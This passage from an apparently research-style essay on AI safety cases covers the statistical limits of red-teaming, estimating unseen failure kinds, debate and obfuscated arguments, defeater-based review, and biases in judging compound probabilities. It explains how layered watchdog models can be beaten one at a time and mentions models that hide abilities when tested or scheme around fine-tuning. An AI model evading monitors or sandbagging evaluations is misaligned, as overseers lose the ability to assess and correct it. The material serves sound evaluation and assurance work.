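The rule of three limits the average failure rate only over prompts chosen in the same way as the test prompts. It gives no limit for an adaptive attacker, who looks for prompts that the tester was unlikely to choose. If one prompt in a billion causes a failure, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. Kaur makes the general point that a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on harm in real use without some assumption connecting the test prompts to that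 use.

Using an expert attacker doesn't fix the calculation, because a campaign of a hundred prompts, each building on the last, is one trial and not a hundred. After one failed campaign, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is 95%. After five failed campaigns it is 45%, and after 59 separate failed campaigns it is 5%. These limits apply only to attackers who resemble the experts.

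### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Testing usually turns up some failures, and the developer fixes them. The question is then how many other kinds remain. A method for estimating this came out of wartime codebreaking. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. If *n* observations include *f*₁ kinds of thing that turned up exactly once, the estimated chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

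*f*₁ / *n*.

Suppose a red team runs 1,000 tests and finds 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is 1.2%, because 12 of the 1,000 tests found a kind of failure that no other test found. Any of those 12 tests would have revealed a new kind if it had come last.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, applies this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it crash. He describes meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company's researchers decided mostly from experience. Böhme proposes treating a program's behaviours as ecologists treat species, and using ecologists' formulas to estimate what remains undiscovered.

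If six of the 40 kinds of failure turned up exactly twice, one of these formulas estimates that about 12 more kinds remain undiscovered. Another predicts that a thousand more tests would cut the chance that a test finds a new kind from 1.2% to about 0.4%. A developer could use these estimates to decide whether more testing is worth the cost.

If testing found no failures, *f*₁ and the estimated risk would both be zero, which is absurd. Böhme avoids this by also counting harmless behaviours, such as each part of the program that an input reaches. A failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next test reveals a failure can't be higher than the chance that it reveals any new behaviour.

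Böhme discusses several assumptions behind these estimates. The tests must be independent and drawn in the same way throughout, so a fuzzer that learns from earlier results breaks this assumption. The tester must be able to recognise a failure. The method must also be able to produce the failure, so a phone fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery provides no information about bugs that appear only in that condition. For security, the estimate applies only to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations missing from the data to situations too rare for a model to handle reliably.

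A developer who keeps checking an ordinary 95% upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, has less than 95% confidence in it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. On about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure, this limit was tighter than the usual ones based on Good's method. Even so, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

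Their method also requires the developer to sample from real use, or to know exactly how the test sample differs from it. It counts every new failure equally, whether the agent mislabels a file or deletes a company's database. Li and colleagues concede that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### The red team's ability as a premise

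A red team's failure to find flaws supports a safety case only if the team is as capable as the real adversary. Clymer and colleagues say that this assumption could be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy. They give the example of scaffolding, software that people build around a model to make it more capable. A red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for any task, and somebody may invent better scaffolding after release.

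To support the premise, Clymer and colleagues recommend that the developer identify the likely attackers, assess their resources and motivation, and include a margin of safety. If a model can't do much easier versions of a dangerous task, the red team can miss quite a lot without changing the conclusion. A red team knows how the safeguards work and can try again more easily than an outsider, but users may together put far more effort into attacking a model than its evaluators did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a red team's results can depend heavily on who is on it, what instructions they get, how many rounds they play and which tools the model can use.

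A reviewer can use Bayes' rule to account for doubt about the red team's skill. Suppose she thinks the search had an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw, if one existed, if the team was as good as real attackers, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. If she is 70% sure that it was, the overall chance is 65%. Starting from even odds that there is a flaw, a search that finds nothing then leaves a 26% chance of one, compared with 17% if she were certain the team was as good as real attackers.

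### When the attacker needs every step to work

The asymmetry can also favor the developer, because using a model to do harm normally takes several steps, and the plan fails if any one of them does. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car's brake cable, which may snap too rarely to show up in testing but often enough to fail in some car on the road, so designers fit separate brakes to each wheel. Similarly, a developer could have watchdog models check the model that does the work, so that three models have to go wrong before any harm results. If each goes wrong independently one time in a hundred, all three go wrong together one time in a million.

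This assumes that the attacker must beat all three in a single try. If he can see which one stopped him and keep whatever already works, he can beat them one at a time, with about a hundred attempts each, for an average of about 300 attempts instead of a million. A single trick that fools all three would also defeat the arrangement.

Attackers also have to avoid getting caught. Clymer and colleagues expect failed jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards) to be easier to detect than successful ones, and suggest locking accounts for longer after each failure, as phones do after a wrong PIN. Suppose instead that every failed attempt carries a 10% risk of a permanent ban. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, an attacker has only a 1% chance of succeeding before losing the account. To get back to 63%, the attacker needs about a hundred accounts.

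A red team has to get through this whole chain only if the safety case makes claims only about the final outcome. If the case also claims that each filter stops 99% of attacks, the red team can refute that claim by getting past one filter 5% of the time, even if none of its attacks comes close to causing real harm. Whether the claim about the final outcome still holds then depends on the other filters.

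### Errors that nobody can find

When the argument is long, a challenger may have good reason to think it contains an error but be unable to say where.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which two systems argue about a question and a person judges the result. In the tests, people played the debaters. On physics questions, the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the "obfuscated arguments problem".

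They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and so must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but she would have to factor the number to say reliably, round after round, which one. The dishonest debater can also claim that there must be an error somewhere in the proof that the test works.

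Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone, because a judge can see that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors. In the terms used above, *d* is high for the proof and close to zero for the factors, so a failed search counts for much only in the case of the proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart because the honest ones, like the dishonest ones, were long and needed nearly every step to hold. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

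This is a serious problem for safety cases if challengers must point to a specific flaw. An author could get a bad case accepted, perhaps unintentionally, by making it long enough. But without that requirement, a vague suspicion would defeat any case. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument deserves trust only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. In an argument of 1,000 steps with one fatal error, checking 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If it takes 100 errors to overturn the conclusion, the same check has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

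*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the challenger's task. The prover divides the claim into sub-claims, and the challenger, called the estimator, gives each one a probability instead of looking for the flaw. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. A prover that names the right direction earns more the further off the estimate was.

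Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true sub-claim, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, so he gains very little. Hiding the error no longer helps him, because he has to find a mistake in the estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average, with effort not too far above his. But her effort in the proof grows very fast with the number of sub-claims at each step, and with seven sub-claims it includes a factor of about two million. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed.

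An honest prover can win too, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each sub-claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong, for some fairly small number *ρ*. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a *ρ* of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

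If a conclusion needs all of its sub-claims, *ρ* equals the number of sub-claims, because in the worst case the doubts about them add up. The method saves much work over checking every step only when *ρ* is far below that number. It therefore helps more with a safety case that has some redundancy than with one that needs every claim.

Reviewers could still borrow the basic idea. A challenger who can't locate the flaw could put a probability on each claim, and the author could pick the probability he thinks is most mistaken and have that claim examined closely. If the challenger had marked every claim down to 95% out of habit, the author could pick one with overwhelming evidence and show that her probability was too low. If he couldn't find a probability to dispute, he would have to strengthen the case.

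## Raising and answering objections to a safety argument

When a challenger points to where she thinks a safety argument goes wrong, somebody has to record her objection, find out whether she is right, and decide what happens to the safety case in the meantime. Safety engineers have fairly detailed procedures for this, but there is less agreement about how much a challenger must put forward before the author has to respond.

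### Kinds of defeater

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. If a tester gets working attack code past a chat model's filters, that rebuts the claim that the safeguards hold.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, even if the evidence is correct. The model may really have failed all 200 flaw-finding exercises. But if the exercises used only small programs and real attackers target large ones, the failures don't show that the model would be useless to attackers.

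Goodenough and colleagues also use the term "undermining defeaters" for doubts about the evidence itself. For example, the scores may have come from an earlier version of the model. Checking a version number may be enough to answer that objection, while answering the one about small programs probably means writing new exercises.

### Eliminating doubts one by one

In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough and colleagues propose, confidence in a claim grows only as people remove reasons for doubting it. A passed test adds no confidence until somebody explains which doubt it removes.

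Their example is a medical device with a keypad, and the claim is that nobody could misread the markings on the keys. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Ask what would show that the claim is false. Experts might find an ambiguous marking, or users might press the wrong key because they misread it.
2. Look for evidence against each possibility. A design review found no ambiguous markings, and the logs from user trials show no errors.
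3. Ask how that evidence could mislead. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, the trials too few, the users unusual or the conditions unusual.
4. Remove these doubts with more evidence or argument, and stop when no further doubt is credible.
5. Report what is left.

The third step produces six doubts. In the example, the analysts remove four, leaving those about unusual users and unusual conditions, and write the result as 4|6, or "four out of six".

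A Baconian probability of 4|6 doesn't mean that the claim is 67% likely to be true, and Goodenough and colleagues warn that it is not a fraction. One reason is that doubts differ in importance. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, imagines two objections to a software test report: that the engineers tested the wrong version, and that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Each adds one to the count, though the second is close to absurd. The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the doubts. Graydon cites an example in which the same gap in testing comes out as either 1|2 or 3|4.

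The notation comes from L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who formulated the conjunction paradox. Cohen ordered the tests for a type of hypothesis, starting with those most likely to refute it, and made each test include all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test is then better supported than one that passes only the third, though nobody can say by how much. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering, so a higher count does not always mean better support. A claim at 5|6 may be weaker than one at 4|6 if its one remaining doubt is the serious one. Graydon found no study showing that the count is useful despite this. Goodenough and colleagues care more about the list of remaining doubts than about the number, which seems the right way to use their method.

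A more basic objection is that the list contains only doubts that somebody thought of. An author who lists one doubt and removes it can report 1|1, while an author who lists twenty and removes nineteen reports 19|20 and probably has the better case. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always think of more doubts, but reply that every safety argument stops somewhere and that their method lets reviewers see where. In the keypad example, they also list as a separate doubt the possibility that the analysts have missed a design error. This makes the author defend the search for errors, although it doesn't improve the search.

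Authors can also pad the list with easy defeaters that they include only to refute. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are presumably of this kind. It recommends recording the reason for each defeater and how serious it is, and explaining every dismissal so that reviewers can check it. BlackBerry QNX, a software company that used the eliminative method for a 2018 safety certification, thought the method made its safety case more honest, though this is only the company's impression of its own work.

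### How Assurance 2.0 handles an objection

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method keeps the ordinary form of a safety case but makes its weak points easier to find. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. This usually requires a side condition. In the chat model's case, moving from the listed threats to all threats requires the side condition that the list is complete. An author who can't yet state the right condition can write "something missing here" in its place, which leaves the step visibly unsupported until someone supplies the condition.

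Evidence has to distinguish between the claim and its opposite. One of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss compares how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true and if it were false:

[P(*E* given *C*) − P(*E* given not *C*)] / [P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* given not *C*)].

A confirmation measure compares how likely the evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the model can't do the dangerous tasks, and the evidence is its low scores. An incapable model would score low 95% of the time. If the testers allowed only one attempt per task, a capable model might also score low 60% of the time, and the measure would be 0.23. If they tried hard enough that a capable model would score low only 10% of the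 time, the same scores would give 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend making this comparison informally, with answers like "low" and "high", because they care more about the habit of asking than about the figure.

The same question can expose a badly worded claim. "The system passed 1,000 tests" is true of almost any system if nobody counts the failures in between. The author should claim that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row and failed no others.

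In Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby's *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024), a reviewer attaches a doubt to the claim, step or piece of evidence it concerns. That part of the argument and everything above it, including the top claim, are "unsupported" until somebody investigates. If the investigation confirms the doubt, the safety case author has to change the argument and perhaps the system. If it refutes the doubt, the argument stands and the exchange stays on file for later reviewers with the same worry. The author can also accept a doubt as residual, but must explain in writing why the risk is tolerable, considering both the likelihood and severity of the harm.

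In one example, an electrician says that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A challenger objects that any of the three might fail soon. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but nobody has checked how long the switch and the wiring will last, so the objection stands and the claim that the light works remains unsupported. The electrician has to defend all three parts to answer the objection, just as in the original argument, so the challenger keeps the same advantage.

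It isn't obvious how much credit an author should get for successfully answering an objection. Goodenough and colleagues hold that removing a doubt increases confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues mostly treat a refuted objection as leaving the argument's strength unchanged, and Barrett and colleagues leave the question open. The answer probably depends on whether the reviewer had already allowed for the objection. If she was 80% confident and five of her 20 percentage points of doubt came from it, removing that doubt should raise her confidence to about 84%. If she had never considered the objection, her confidence should have fallen when she heard it, and a good reply only restores it to about its earlier level.

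### Doubts that nobody has thought of

The aim of Assurance 2.0 is "indefeasible" confidence, a judgement so well supported that no credible new information would change it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for residual doubts that the author has examined and accepted, but they write that indefeasibility is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". Taken literally, this means no safety case for a frontier model can be indefeasible, because unknown doubts are always possible.

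Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* offers a more realistic standard, which is met when the reviewer can't imagine any information that would change the conclusion. People can meet this standard, but reviewers who are worse at imagining such information will meet it sooner.

In the cyber case that Barrett and colleagues studied, for example, some doubt might remain about whether monitoring would catch unforeseen kinds of attack in time. To accept that doubt, the developer has to estimate how likely these attacks are and how much damage they would do, before anyone can describe them. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could make this estimate convincingly, and suggest relying more on resilience, which is society's ability to absorb the harm or recover from it.

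A regulator would do better to ask how people searched for objections to a safety argument than whether the argument is indefeasible, meaning that no new information would overturn it. She can find out who searched, for how long and with what access, and whether they would have found a problem planted to test them.

### Outside challengers and the order of work

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company. Despite the name, they are challengers and not a red team. They would review the case last, after two internal rounds. The people who wrote the case look for flaws first, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't work on it go next, and then outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. The writers revise the case after each round.

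The reasoning is that authors want to show that the system is safe and challengers want to find flaws, so their biases pull in opposite directions, like those of opposing lawyers. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. But the biases will cancel out only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched, and they won't be if the developer chooses the challengers, pays them and decides what they can see.

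A thorough search will produce more objections than anyone can deal with at once. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the biggest redesign. They rank the rest by a score:

priority = (likelihood + effect) / effort.

All three inputs run from 0 to 1, and the developer can give them different weights. Likelihood is the chance that an investigation will uphold the objection. Effect is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the investigation refuted the objection. Effort is a rough guess at the work involved.

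These are the scores for three invented objections to the chat model's safety case, with equal weights. The last column multiplies likelihood by effect instead of adding them.

| Objection | Likelihood | Effect | Effort | Priority | Priority if multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 200 exercises has a wrong answer key | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.10 |
| The testers allowed only one attempt per task | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
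| The model recognises tests and hides its abilities | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

The formula ranks the objection about the wrong answer key far ahead of the others, although it hardly matters to the conclusion. Fixing one answer key first does no harm, but fifty such objections would delay work on the serious ones. Because the formula adds likelihood and effect, an objection that is probably right scores high even if it is trivial. Barrett and colleagues note that effects tend to be much smaller numbers than likelihoods, and advise developers to try different weights. In this example, effect would need about 27 times the weight of likelihood before the objection about hidden abilities took first place. Multiplying likelihood by effect puts the answer key last without any adjustment.

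The likelihoods are also hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues had fifty copies of a small language model play experts from different fields and judge eight objections to the cyber template. Seven came out between 62% and 73%, a range too narrow to help much with ranking. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning, came out at 19%.

### What a challenger must produce

Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rule, any stated doubt, even "I think there's something missing here," leaves the top claim unsupported until somebody deals with the doubt. This protects the reviewer who senses a problem before she can describe it, and it does little harm when the people raising doubts are coworkers who want the case to succeed. Bloomfield and colleagues assume roughly this setting, since they expect authors to resolve doubts during development or early assessment.

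A hostile challenger could exploit a rule that the author must answer every objection. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested language models for finding more defeaters, and a challenger could use the same technique to produce 300 objections in an afternoon. At half a day each, answering them would take the author 150 working days. The important objections may also get worse answers because they are hard to pick out from the rest.

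*Certus* (2025) presents a language for calculating confidence in such arguments and treats the credibility of an objection as a matter of degree, so a weak doubt lowers confidence a little without blocking the whole case. That helps with the absurd objections, but somebody still has to read all 300 and decide how credible each one is.

A stricter rule would make the challenger name the claim or step she doubts, explain specifically how it could be wrong and say why that would matter. If she objected that the tests were unrealistic, she would have to add, for example, that the testers gave the model no web access, while real attackers would let it look up known flaws. Most trivial objections would fail this requirement because the challenger couldn't explain how they would change the conclusion.

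Requiring every objection to describe a failure mechanism would exclude some good doubts. A challenger may be right that an obfuscated argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. She may also doubt that a threat list is complete because two people wrote it in a morning, even though she can't name a missing threat. The second objection should still count, because she has given a specific reason to distrust the search for threats.

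The strictest rule for objections accepts only a demonstrated failure, such as a working attack. It produces the fewest false alarms, and other people can check the result. But some of the most serious doubts are nearly impossible to demonstrate. If a model hides its abilities whenever it recognises a test, challengers who test it may see nothing wrong. They may also lack access to the model or the money for a long search. Showing that a model can help with a very dangerous attack may be dangerous or illegal. Under this rule, a developer could also protect a weak case by giving challengers less access.

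A review can vary the response it requires from the author according to what the challenger has produced. The author could dismiss a bare doubt with one recorded sentence. If the challenger gave a specific mechanism for failure, or a specific reason to distrust the search, the author would have to answer in writing before approval. If the challenger demonstrated a failure, the review would treat the affected claim as false until the author fixed the problem or showed that the demonstration was wrong. When only the developer can run the decisive test, the developer should have to run it or let the challenger do so.

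### Short arguments and explicit ones

The number of objections an author has to answer also depends on how many assumptions the argument makes. In a 2017 dialogue on the "security mindset", Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts people who imagine attacks and block them one by one with people who look for a short argument, with as few assumptions as possible, that a system is secure. In one of his examples, an ordinarily cautious engineer might encrypt a file of users' passwords, while a better one stores only a scrambled form of each password, from which it is very hard to recover the original. The security argument then no longer has to assume that nobody will ever read the file.

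Assurance 2.0 asks authors to write out every side condition, which makes the argument longer and gives challengers more to attack. This seems to conflict with keeping arguments short, but a short argument may just leave its assumptions unstated. For example, "The model scored badly, so it is safe" leaves out assumptions about the threat list, the tests and the testers' effort. Those assumptions can still be false, and leaving them out only makes them harder to challenge.

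A developer can also shorten the argument by changing the system so that the case needs fewer assumptions. Suppose the developer releases a customer-service version of the chat model that can only choose among 500 prewritten answers. Reviewers can read all 500. The case no longer depends on how well anyone tested the model's abilities, because even a very capable model couldn't write attack code by choosing among those answers. It depends mainly on the answers being harmless and on nobody being able to make the system produce anything else. However, the restricted product is much less useful, and a developer who wants to sell a general-purpose model can't shorten the argument nearly as far.

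Writing out the assumptions is still a good way to discover which ones a redesign could remove. For those that remain, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest moving standard reasoning, such as what makes a test procedure sound, into separate documents that experts review once and many safety cases can use. This shortens the main argument without hiding anything, though each author must still show that the standard reasoning applies to their system.

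## Experiments on how people judge compound claims

Authors and reviewers often have to judge by intuition how likely a whole safety case is to be right. Psychologists have studied such judgements since at least the 1970s, mostly using students and problems with known answers. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right, and they adjust their judgements far too little when a list of causes is missing half its entries.

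### Bets on several events at once

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several. For example, the choice might be between drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red and drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting each one back. The second bet wins 48% of the time, slightly less often than the first, but the 90% makes it look better. Bar-Hillel found that people's judgments of the overall chance were biased towards the chances of the separate events. They overrated bets that required every event to happen and underrated bets that required only one.

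An author who is 95% sure of each of seven claims will therefore tend to feel nearly 95% sure of the whole case, when the figure should be about 70% if the claims are independent. Asking instead whether at least one claim is false probably won't help. The chance of that is about 30%, but people also underestimate how likely it is that at least one of several unlikely things will happen.

Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked volunteers recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon to look at sets of three spinners and estimate the chance that all three arrows would land on black. The true chances for the 12 sets were 0.2%, 1.6% or 12.5%. The combined chance can never be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner, but only 22% of the volunteers kept to this rule on all 12 sets, and 27% broke it on at least ten. Even those who broke it no more than twice gave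 average estimates of at least 1% for the 0.2% sets. People judged single spinners fairly accurately, so most of the error came from combining them. But all of the combined chances were small, and people tend to overestimate small chances, so the size of the error may not carry over to claims that are each 95% likely.

Fischhoff told some volunteers to imagine winning $100 if all three arrows landed on black, and their estimates of that chance were no higher than the other volunteers'. An imaginary prize is a weak test of wishful thinking. But if the error comes from how people combine chances rather than from what they hope is true, it will affect authors and challengers alike, so it won't cancel out the way Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to.

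The volunteers who mostly kept to the rule also gave estimates about twice as high for three equal spinners as for three very unequal ones with the same overall chance. For example, three spinners at 25% each are about as likely to all land on black as spinners at 6%, 36% and 71%. Similarly, a safety case with one obviously weak claim may look worse than a case whose claims are all equally doubtful, even if both cases are equally likely to be right. The gap in the estimates largely disappeared for volunteers who saw percentages instead of spinners, which is a modest argument for writing the numbers down.

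Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* that giving people more experience of the separate events made their estimates for the combinations follow the true chances more closely, but the estimates were still too high.

### Does the mistake survive outside the laboratory?

Much of the later research concerns a cruder mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more likely than A alone. In the best-known example, people read about an outspoken woman called Linda and rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller". In *Frequency Estimation and Semantic Ambiguity Do Not Eliminate Conjunction Bias, When It Occurs*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated an earlier study of Linda and a second character, James. They found the fallacy again for Linda but probably not for James.

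Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that at least 80% of judgements show the conjunction fallacy for some events, while for others it is very rare. They attribute this variation to random noise in people's judgements. We therefore can't take a rate from one of these experiments and apply it to safety case reviewers.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) found that small payments reduced the fallacy, and that letting people consult each other reduced it dramatically, especially when groups grew from two people to three. They doubt that it matters much in real economic decisions, though other experimenters found that people made the mistake just as often when betting. A team of engineers who check each other's work will probably not rate a whole case as more likely than its weakest claim, but they could still overrate it. If a case rests on seven independent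 claims that are each 95% likely, it is about 70% likely to hold, so a team that gave it 90% would avoid the fallacy and still be 20 points too high.

### Causes left off the list

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, first published in 1978, in which students saw a fault tree for a car that won't start. Some saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh marked "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

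The students with a shortened tree moved very little of the missing branches' share to "all other problems". They would have moved all of it if they had noticed what was missing. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did the same task.

| Participants | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have been | What they gave it | Part of the missing share moved to "other" |
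|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, while students with the same tree moved 16%. But the mechanics still gave "other" only about half of what they should have, and there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other.

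In a second experiment, people given a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. This is worrying for anyone who reviews a threat list, because a missing threat should make the reviewer more doubtful but may instead lower her estimate of the total risk.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability: people find it harder to think of causes that the tree doesn't mention.
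- Ambiguity: people can't always tell where a cause belongs, so they may count a missing one under a branch they can see.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this kind and that ambiguity can make the problem worse. The assumption of completeness behind credibility may be reasonable for a diagram of a car, but a reviewer who makes it about a threat list takes for granted what the author is supposed to prove.

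In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) suggest another explanation, which is that people start by giving every category on the page an equal share and then adjust too little. "Other" would then start at 14% with seven categories and at 25% with four, which is about 1.8 times as high. The students' estimates rose by the same factor when the first three branches were missing, but nearly threefold when the other three were, so the number of categories can't fully explain the rise. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker in people who knew the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

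Ding and Feldman partly replicated the effect in *Revisiting Partition Priming in Judgment under Uncertainty*, which repeated some of the older experiments with 603 Americans. One question asked either how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day next week, or how likely the hottest day was to be Sunday. These mean the same, but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Overall, the wording changed people's estimates, though by less than in the original experiments, and had no consistent effect on their choices between bets.

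An author can therefore influence the reviewer just by how he divides the threat list. If people start by giving each category an equal share, "other threats" begins at 11% beside eight named threats and at 33% beside two broad groups that cover the same ground. An author could do this without intending to mislead.

A reviewer who scores completeness as a separate claim will therefore tend to score it too high if she reads the author's list of threats first. She could write her own list before looking at his. If two people write lists separately, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many threats both have missed. Suppose one lists 20 threats, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both. If the lists are independent, the second person found half of the first person's threats, so her 15 are probably about half of the total. That suggests about 30 threats, of which the two have found 25.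 The estimate will be too low if they tend to miss the same threats, as two people with the same training often do.

### What people mean by 99% sure

Barrett and colleagues calculated that each of the seven components in their cyber example needs about 99.3% confidence. People who say they are that sure are often wrong. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which 66 people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, though they should have been right 99% of the time. At a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. A second group, which first heard a lecture on probability and overconfidence, did somewhat better but was still right only 83% of the time at odds of 50 to 1 or higher.

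If claims that a reviewer rated 99% likely were true only 73% of the time, seven such independent claims would all be true only 11% of the time. That is too pessimistic as a forecast for safety cases, because reviewers have evidence in front of them and the people in the experiment were answering from memory. But experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed, and each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer. All seven ranges missed it, though because the engineers were judging the same embankment, this is closer to one piece of evidence for overconfidence than to seven.

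Agreement between pieces of evidence can also make people too confident. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, point out that people trust a prediction more when the information behind it is consistent, even though the consistency often comes from redundancy. For example, if a model scores badly on three sets of flaw-finding exercises that all use small programs, the second and third results add little evidence, but a reviewer may still feel much more reassured than she did after the first.

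### Diagrams, devil's advocates and expert teams

Many safety case methods rely on the idea that reviewers find more mistakes in an argument when it is explicit, especially when it is drawn as a diagram. Little controlled evidence supports this. Researchers could test it directly by planting the same errors in a prose version and a diagram of the same argument, randomly assigning reviewers to one or the other, and recording the errors they find, the false alarms they raise and the time they take.

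The fault tree experiments give some indirect reason for caution about diagrams, because a tidy diagram did not make people notice that half the causes were missing. A diagram can help a reviewer follow the argument without helping her see what the author left out. Barrett and colleagues recommend using visuals where possible to tell executives how confident they should be in a safety case. If developers do this, the visuals should probably include a prominent box for unlisted threats, with its own estimate, although the car experiment suggests that people will underrate that box too.

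There is also little evidence on how well devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against a view whether or not they disagree with it, work in reviews of safety cases. Psychologists have compared them with sincere dissenters mostly in small groups making quick decisions, which are very different from technical reviews. An assigned challenger can attack a colleague's work without giving offence, but the colleague may dismiss the objections as part of the job. Someone who believes the system is unsafe is harder to dismiss and may search longer for problems. The missile defence review doesn't settle which role works better, because being an outsider is different from both.

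Most of the experiments on probability are also very unlike the work of an expert team. Fischhoff's volunteers earned $5 for 75 minutes of unrelated tasks, one of which involved the spinners. A safety case team may have months, and its members can look things up, argue with each other and use a calculator. If they write down a probability for each claim, they should be able to avoid most mistakes in combining them. Missing threats are a more serious problem because no calculation will reveal them.

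These experiments also can't show how large stakes affect such a team. People have more reason to be careful when lives depend on the answer, but a team that has spent a year on a model its company wants to release also has a reason to stop looking for problems. Psychologists distinguish reasoning that aims at an accurate answer from reasoning that aims at a particular answer, and Barrett and colleagues worry that safety case authors will do the second. For example, the authors might pick test tasks unlikely to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Accident inquiries are probably better evidence about this than experiments with students.

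### Language models as challengers

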